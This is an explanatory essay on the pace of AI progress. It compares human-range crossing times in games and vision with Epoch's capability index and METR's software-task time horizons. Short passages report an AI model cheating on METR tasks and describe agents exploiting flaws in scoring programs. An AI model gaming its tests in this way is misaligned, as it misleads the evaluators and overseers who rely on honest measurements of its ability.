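AI crossed the human range much faster on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In the usual test, a system makes five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to, and its answer counts as right if any guess is correct. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI went from untrained to trained human level in three years, from 2012 to 2015.

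To find the untrained level, AI Impacts staff and a few friends took the test themselves. The five people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The best system in the 2010 contest scored 71.8%, just below the lowest of these scores. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples), scored 84.7%, which beat the median but not the best person. Measuring from the best person's level would therefore make the time from beginner to champion even shorter, and measuring from the worst person's level could add at most two years.

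The trained level is the score of one person, the better of two annotators who learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. That annotator made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 images. In 2015 a network reached an error rate of 4.5%. A difference that small could be due to chance in a sample of 1,500, so the network may have only matched the annotator.

One practised annotator is a much lower standard than a world chess champion. Millions of people play chess, and the best have studied it since childhood, whereas almost nobody trains to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. A comparable endpoint in chess might be an average player, rated around 1,500 points. Improving by 42 points a year, programs would have needed about 16 years to reach that level from 800. The lower endpoint therefore probably explains a good part of the gap between three years for image recognition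 and 49 for chess, but image recognition was still faster after this adjustment.

The detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, gives a different picture of progress in vision. Researchers score a system on its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compared systems with the averages of 14 eye doctors:

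| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average eye doctor | 82% | 95% |
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google system, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The 1996 algorithm already caught more disease than the average doctor, but it also raised more false alarms. Google's system performed about as well as the eight doctors in its own study. Johnson says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates are 20 years apart. Nobody measured how long AI took to go from an untrained person's level to an expert's, because the first algorithm was already near expert level.

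Progress in between looks much more like a long plateau and a late jump than like the steady climb in chess. A 2007 system had a specificity of 77% and a sensitivity of 86%, a 2013 system had 59% and 97%, and a 2016 rival to Google's had 94% and 72%. Researchers tested these systems on different sets of images, so the apparent decline since 1996 means little. The last short stretch took far longer than crossing the whole human range on ImageNet, which suggests that AI doesn't always move through that range quickly in vision.

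A system's performance in a clinic also depends on image quality and working conditions. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in Thailand in which a system matched retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images as too poor to read. Poor lighting, connection problems and disrupted workflows also affected screening. If the task is to screen everyone who comes in, these systems were further from matching specialists than their accuracy suggests.

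### Below and above the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long AI spent at each task before reaching the human range, and how long it had gone on improving afterwards:

| Task | Years below | Years inside | Years above, to 2020 | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | 14 or more | highest human rating |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | 3 or more | top-ranked player |
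| English draughts | about 4, under 10 | about 38, over 33 | 13, then solved | best player ever |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 20 | 2 or more | strong professional |
| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 | 5 or more | one practised annotator |

AI spent most of its time inside the human range in the games, but below it on ImageNet. The time spent below the range depends partly on the starting date chosen. For chess it is zero, because the first complete program already played like a beginner. By 1951 Alan Turing had worked out a chess program on paper, which took a person up to half an hour to calculate for each move, and counting from then would add six years. The 14 years for ImageNet are counted from a 1998 image-recognition network. Counting from the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, gives two years.

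The figures for years spent above the human range are mostly minimums, because the studies stopped in 2020 while the programs went on improving. The best chess program on the Swedish list was rated 3,558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka passed the human record. Progress neither slowed down nor sped up at the top of the human range. Chessdom's *New record* later reported a rating of 3,707 for the program Stockfish, on a different list of computer players. Against a program rated several hundred points above him, Carlsen would score only a few points in every hundred games.

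Draughts is the exception, because there is a limit to how well anyone can play it. Geller (2007) reported in *Checkmate for checkers* that researchers had produced a program that nobody could beat. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so programs could still get better at beating weak opponents but could not do better than draw against a perfect one.

### Are board games a special case?

Most of the tasks on which AI was slow to go from beginner to champion are board games, such as backgammon, which took about two decades. AI Impacts acknowledged that progress elsewhere might be different. Grace noted in 2015 that Go, chess, poker and backgammon programs used different algorithms, but that the problems were similar enough that they could all be exceptions. The clearest cases of AI crossing the human range in years rather than decades were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and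 some kinds of perception, and ImageNet fits that description fairly well.

On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating Ken Jennings, one of the show's greatest, in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from a beginner to a weaker champion was at least four times as great, which would mean AI took at least a decade to go from beginner to top champion. If that guess is right, looking only at the final stage makes the whole rise seem much faster than it was.

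These cases refute the idea that AI must cross the human range quickly on every task because human brains are similar. They are weaker evidence about general systems. Grace argued that if an AI combines many narrow skills, each passing through the human range gradually and at a different time, its overall ability should not rise much faster than the skills do. This is reasonable if engineers have to build each skill separately, as they did for the game programs, but less convincing if one training method improves all the skills together.

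Training may also widen the range of human skill in games. Chess champions differ from beginners largely because they have spent years on chess, and AI Impacts suggested that training might account for less of the variation in general intelligence. If so, the human range could be narrower in general intelligence than in chess.

The chess figures can also show how much a crossing time depends on the growth of resources. As a rough model:

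crossing time = human range ÷ (gain per tenfold increase in computing power × tenfold increases per year)

At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and 0.14 tenfold increases a year, crossing the 2,082-point range should take about 61 years. It actually took 49. If computing power had grown tenfold every year, roughly the recent growth in effective compute for language models, the crossing would have taken under nine years.

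A system that worked like a brain could also gain more from extra computing power than chess programs did. Grace estimated that chess programs gained 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled, and that human brains might gain about 300 from a doubling in size. The estimate for brains combines the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence with an unsupported estimate of how intelligence affects chess ratings. At 300 points per doubling, programs would have crossed the chess range in about 15 years even at the slow historical growth in computing power, and in about two years if that power had grown tenfold annually. Grace called the correlations behind the estimate "problematic but nevertheless suggestive", and the records of game programs cannot be used to test them, because none of those programs worked like a brain.

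## How fast do general capability scores rise?

Elo ratings have no upper limit, so researchers could keep measuring chess programs long after the programs had passed every human player. But researchers mostly test language models on benchmarks, which tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how misleading a single test's scores can be. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on Tier 4, the hardest level, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 98%. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 88% to 98%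 takes as much improvement as going from 52% to 88%, so the small gain after the rapid rise in the first half of 2026 doesn't mean that mathematical ability almost stopped improving.

Benchmark scores also fail to show progress among models that are too weak for the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. On a multiple-choice test with four options, weak models all score about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

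### Joining the tests together

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model m has a capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. A logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve, links them:

score(m, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

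A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is essentially the Elo formula with a test in place of the opponent, except that each test has its own slope.

A benchmark's slope, or how steeply its score rises with capability, depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

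| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If the best models' general capability scores rise by 14 points a year, which is close to the recent rate, the models will go from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. How fast AI appears to improve therefore depends heavily on the test.

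A small example shows how the method compares models that took different tests. Suppose there are three tests, easy, medium and hard, each with a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on the medium one. A newer model scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on the hard one. Rearranging the formula turns a score p into a gap between capability and difficulty:

C − D = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

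A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, and a score of 90% means it is ln(9) ÷ 0.1, or about 22 points, higher. On the medium test, the older model scored 50% and the newer one 90%, so the newer model leads by about 22 points, although the two have only one test in common.

By the same reasoning, the hard test is 22 points above the medium one and 44 above the easy one. We can also estimate the missing results: the older model should score 10% on the hard test, and the newer one about 99% on the easy test. If a third model scores 90% on the hard test, it must be about 44 points ahead of the oldest model, even though the two took none of the same tests.

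The example assumes the slopes are known. If the medium test's slope were 0.2, the newer model's lead would be only 11 points, and scores from two models are not enough to tell which slope is right. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They then adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

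The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't automatically give newer models higher scores. Even though it reduces each model to a single number, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI used the index to look for a change in the rate of progress between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record when they came out. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

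The 90% ranges are 6 to 11 points a year for the first rate and 13 to 18 for the second, and the estimated speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

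The first rate is the less certain of the two. Epoch normally leaves out models from before 2023 because few benchmark results exist for them, but for this analysis it included some with only three results. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, has an estimated score of 109, with a range of 89 to 116. The range for GPT-5 Pro, from 2025, is less than five points wide. The first line covers little more than two years, so its slope depends a lot on the early models' true scores.

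Progress in those years was also uneven. GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year after March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by about a third of a point. As of the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, no model since GPT-4 had held the record for much more than three months. Because the records are so unevenly spaced, a line through a handful of models gives only a rough idea of the underlying rate.

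Ho and colleagues had also found that progress sped up in April 2024, to 1.95 times its earlier rate. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so their result alone is weak evidence. It also isn't independent of Epoch's, since both come from much the same benchmark scores. Anyone who had extended the old trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's scores.

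The most likely cause is reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. The fitting method may explain the gap, because two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would make the estimated date earlier.

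### Four measures and eight curves

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the time horizon from the nonprofit METR (how long a software task AI can complete half the time), and two indexes that Epoch built for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. This is a better test than checking how closely each curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

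Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch selected and spaced the data in other ways, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

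A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

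The comparison doesn't show what caused the acceleration on the other three measures, because within a few months developers began using more computing power for each answer, did more reinforcement learning, and built models that write out their reasoning. Most of the measured gains are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. This makes reinforcement learning much easier, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where success is harder to judge.

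Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Curves that later diverge widely can be nearly identical over a short period. Suppose one index rises by 14 points every year, while another rises by 13.3 points in the first year and then by 10% more each year than the year before. After one year they are only 0.7 points apart, which is well within the uncertainty on most models' scores, and after two years both have gained about 28 points. After ten years, the first has gained 140 points and the second about 212.

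The shape of the curve matters for takeoff speed because it suggests what caused the rise. Two straight lines would be consistent with a single change in how developers train models, followed by steady progress. An exponential or hyperbolic curve would be consistent with recursive self-improvement. The data available in April 2026 could not rule out either.

### The scores in late 2026

Epoch AI updated the ECI trend with data from 1 September 2026 and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The earlier figures were about 15 and 8, and they differ partly because Epoch sorted models by type this time rather than by date. The non-reasoning line also starts with GPT-4, which scored about three points above the line, and this high starting point makes the later gains look smaller.

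Epoch describes the rise in scores among reasoning models as linear. Its trend line is based on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The later models did not score clearly above the line, as they should have if AI had been dramatically speeding up its own development during those 21 months.

The November results are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Extending the line to 12 November gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% range for the next record of 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but called the score "just one data point".

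Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend line, or five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch had meanwhile changed its statistical method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The record score also rose by nearly 12 points in the five months after Claude Fable 5, about twice what the trend predicts. But a rate calculated from two models is very unreliable, because each score could be wrong by several points. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR has estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's internal version of the index.

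### What a point means

The zero point and unit of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, and so would doubling those values and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 100 and 200, the recent rate would be 70 points a year instead of 14. The ratio between two rates doesn't depend on the units, so reasoning models would still be improving a little over twice as fast as non-reasoning models.

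The two reference models give a rough sense of how large a point is. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so 20 points is the difference between two leading models released nearly 14 months apart.

Points can also be converted into training compute. Ho and colleagues compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes within each generation, which used the same algorithms and data but different amounts of training compute. Their results imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 9 points on the ECI scale, or between 7 and 11 depending on the generation. If algorithms had stopped improving, a gain of 14 points a year would have required multiplying training compute by about thirty every year. They estimated that better algorithms alone produced a little over half of the annual gain, but the true share could be anywhere from under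 a fifth to nearly all of it.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the unit, so a straight line on the ECI is compatible with very rapid change in what AI can do. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year. A gain of 14 points also multiplies a model's ratio of marks won to marks lost by about 3 on WeirdML and 19 on ARC-AGI.

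The index can't give a crossing time, because it has no natural human endpoints. In chess, beginners and champions have ratings, but Epoch calculates the ECI from models' results alone. Researchers could give people the same tests, but the results might not fit the formula. A single number works fairly well for language models because those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Human experts are more specialised. An outstanding mathematician may know little biology and be unable to program. Epoch warns that a highly specialised AI model can also score low despite being very capable in its field.

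### Which tests, and training for them

A model's score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall when it first appeared on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. An index with more software tests could have ranked Fable 5.1 above Astra.

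These specialised scores can't be used to compare how fast AI is improving in mathematics and in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that all of them are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at everything else.

Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are often unrealistic. If developers improve models fastest in the areas that benchmarks cover best, the index will rise faster than AI's ability at work in general. Adding tests of weaker skills could have the opposite effect. For example, in July 2026 Epoch released EBR-bench, in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they learned from experience. Arbitrary choices also affect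 the index. In the original method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, or publish only their best results. Epoch runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the second problem but not the first. Training for benchmarks inflates the measured rate of progress only if its effect grows. If it had added 5 points to every model since 2023, the slope would be the same. If its effect had grown from nothing in early 2023 to 10 points in late 2026, it would account for nearly 3 of the 14 points gained each year. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with some of the acceleration coming from training for the kinds of task in other benchmarks, although that could be a real improvement in those skills.

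Perfect scores are a newer problem. Under the logistic formula, only a model of infinite capability would be expected to score 100%, so Epoch's current method counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. Tim H raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026), a week after Epoch announced the new method. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, which makes each estimate somewhat more reliable, but Epoch will have to keep adding harder benchmarks for improving models to meet that condition.

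## How fast does the length of software tasks that AI can finish grow?

The ECI has no human endpoints, but METR rates models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

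### Timing people, then models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks ranged from looking up a fact to training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories).

METR first hires people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average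 would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and see the results. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

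Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β for each model. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two numbers imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 about a two-in-three chance of finishing a one-hour task and about a one-in-four chance of finishing an eight-hour one.

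When an AI system has a 50% chance of finishing tasks of a given length, it often succeeds every time at some of them and fails every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the system's success rate suggests.

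### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. It rose from a couple of seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the rate more cautiously at one to four doublings a year, or twofold to 16-fold annual growth.

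A doubling time in months converts to yearly growth like this:

yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time)

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows about 11-fold. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 35 and the faster one by about 1,250.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, which had little effect on the scores. It then calculated the doubling time for models released since three different dates:

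| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely changes because METR didn't retest the earliest models and reused their old scores. The trend in the second row became steeper because the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the change in doubling time from 165 days to 131 is weak evidence of faster AI progress, especially as the 95% intervals (129 to 211 days, and 107 to 161) overlap a lot.

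The doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. With either set of tasks, it is much shorter when measured from 2024 than from 2019, which fits Epoch AI's finding that growth in this measure sped up when reasoning models arrived. But the period since 2024 is short, so a few models strongly affect that estimate.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. Results up to November 2026 don't show a slowdown.

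It is harder to tell whether growth is exponential or faster. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A later reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curves, some faster than exponential, fit the data equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Growth may eventually have to outpace any exponential, because an AI that could do work of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a quantity that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite.

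### The measurements of 2026

METR's estimates rose from minutes to more than a working day in about three years:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
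| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows predate a correction in March 2026, when METR fixed a statistical mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure seems closest to what an employer would want, although it could underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a bigger gap than the one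 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview.

On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

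The growth from one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours by November 2026 supports that rate, since it amounts to 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one about every four months. At the original seven-month rate, models would have reached 40 hours only in early 2028. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two rates. If the true figure for November were only 20 hours, the doubling time would still be under five months.

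### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point on a model's curve, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Even after the January revision, only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, and none took over 30. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

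If the five longest tasks all take 20 hours and the slope is 0.8, the formula gives a horizon of 12 hours for a model that solves two of them and 33 hours for a model that solves three. METR's fit also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the estimate steadier, but this helps less when the model passes most of them.

The fit also depends on results far from the 50% point. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry showed that giving Claude Opus 4.6 full marks on every task shorter than 15 minutes would lower its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon would fall because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% further out. Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a handful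 of machine-learning problems on which it did very well.

Some researchers respond to saturation by leaving out the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, fits its trend only to models with horizons of up to 16 hours. This avoids the least reliable figures but could make growth look slower than it is, because near the cutoff it excludes models whose horizons METR overestimates and keeps those whose horizons METR underestimates.

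Longer tasks are expensive to make. If four people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR pays for 160 hours of skilled work. Twenty such tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Projects that last months are also rarely self-contained, since they usually involve other people. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI replaces someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that could be used to distinguish the two.

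Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with the time people need. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. There could be other flat or steep stretches among tasks that take weeks. If so, the horizon could suddenly jump or stall while the underlying ability improves steadily.

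### Whose hours?

METR's timings come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. It says that someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. A 12-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only four hours of work for an experienced employee.

This affects estimates of what AI can do today much more than estimates of how fast it is improving. If employees are three times as fast on tasks of every length, all the horizons shrink by a factor of three and the doubling time stays the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon triples in under six months, which makes up the difference. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. For example, knowing a project could save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make METR's trend too steep.

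The timings are also weakest for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and estimated the rest. Barry found that 80% of such estimates fall within about a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest tend to include those whose lengths METR overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. But METR also ignores the time people spend on failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are.

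*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The doubling time is stable because the horizons cover a wide range. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every five months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half METR's estimate, there would have been 5.5 doublings, each taking just under six months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the hard tasks look too short and could change the growth rate.

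### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check the results. Most jobs are messier, and Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks. Automatic scoring can also miss faults that a person would notice. METR asked the maintainers of software projects to review code changes written by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half. If that proportion held for tasks of every length, an agent would have to pass the tests every time to reach 50% success by the maintainers' standard, so its 50% horizon would be very short.

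Developers can also use automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that METR measures. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which OpenAI openly targets in training, and solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The post does not claim that developers train models to do well on METR's chart, but such training is a good reason not to apply the trend to other kinds of work. In METR's own tests, horizons on some visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

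METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing good experiments is a large part of AI research, so a week-long horizon on programming tasks is not evidence that AI can do a week of a researcher's work.

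### Half the time is not dependable

Many tasks are worth handing over only if the AI nearly always succeeds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a simple model to METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider, at more than fivefold for GPT-5 and roughly tenfold for Claude Opus 4.6.

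Analysts disagree even about which way to correct the 80% figures. Barry's alternative curves raised them by up to 100%, whereas *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that they are about ten times too high because METR doesn't allow for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

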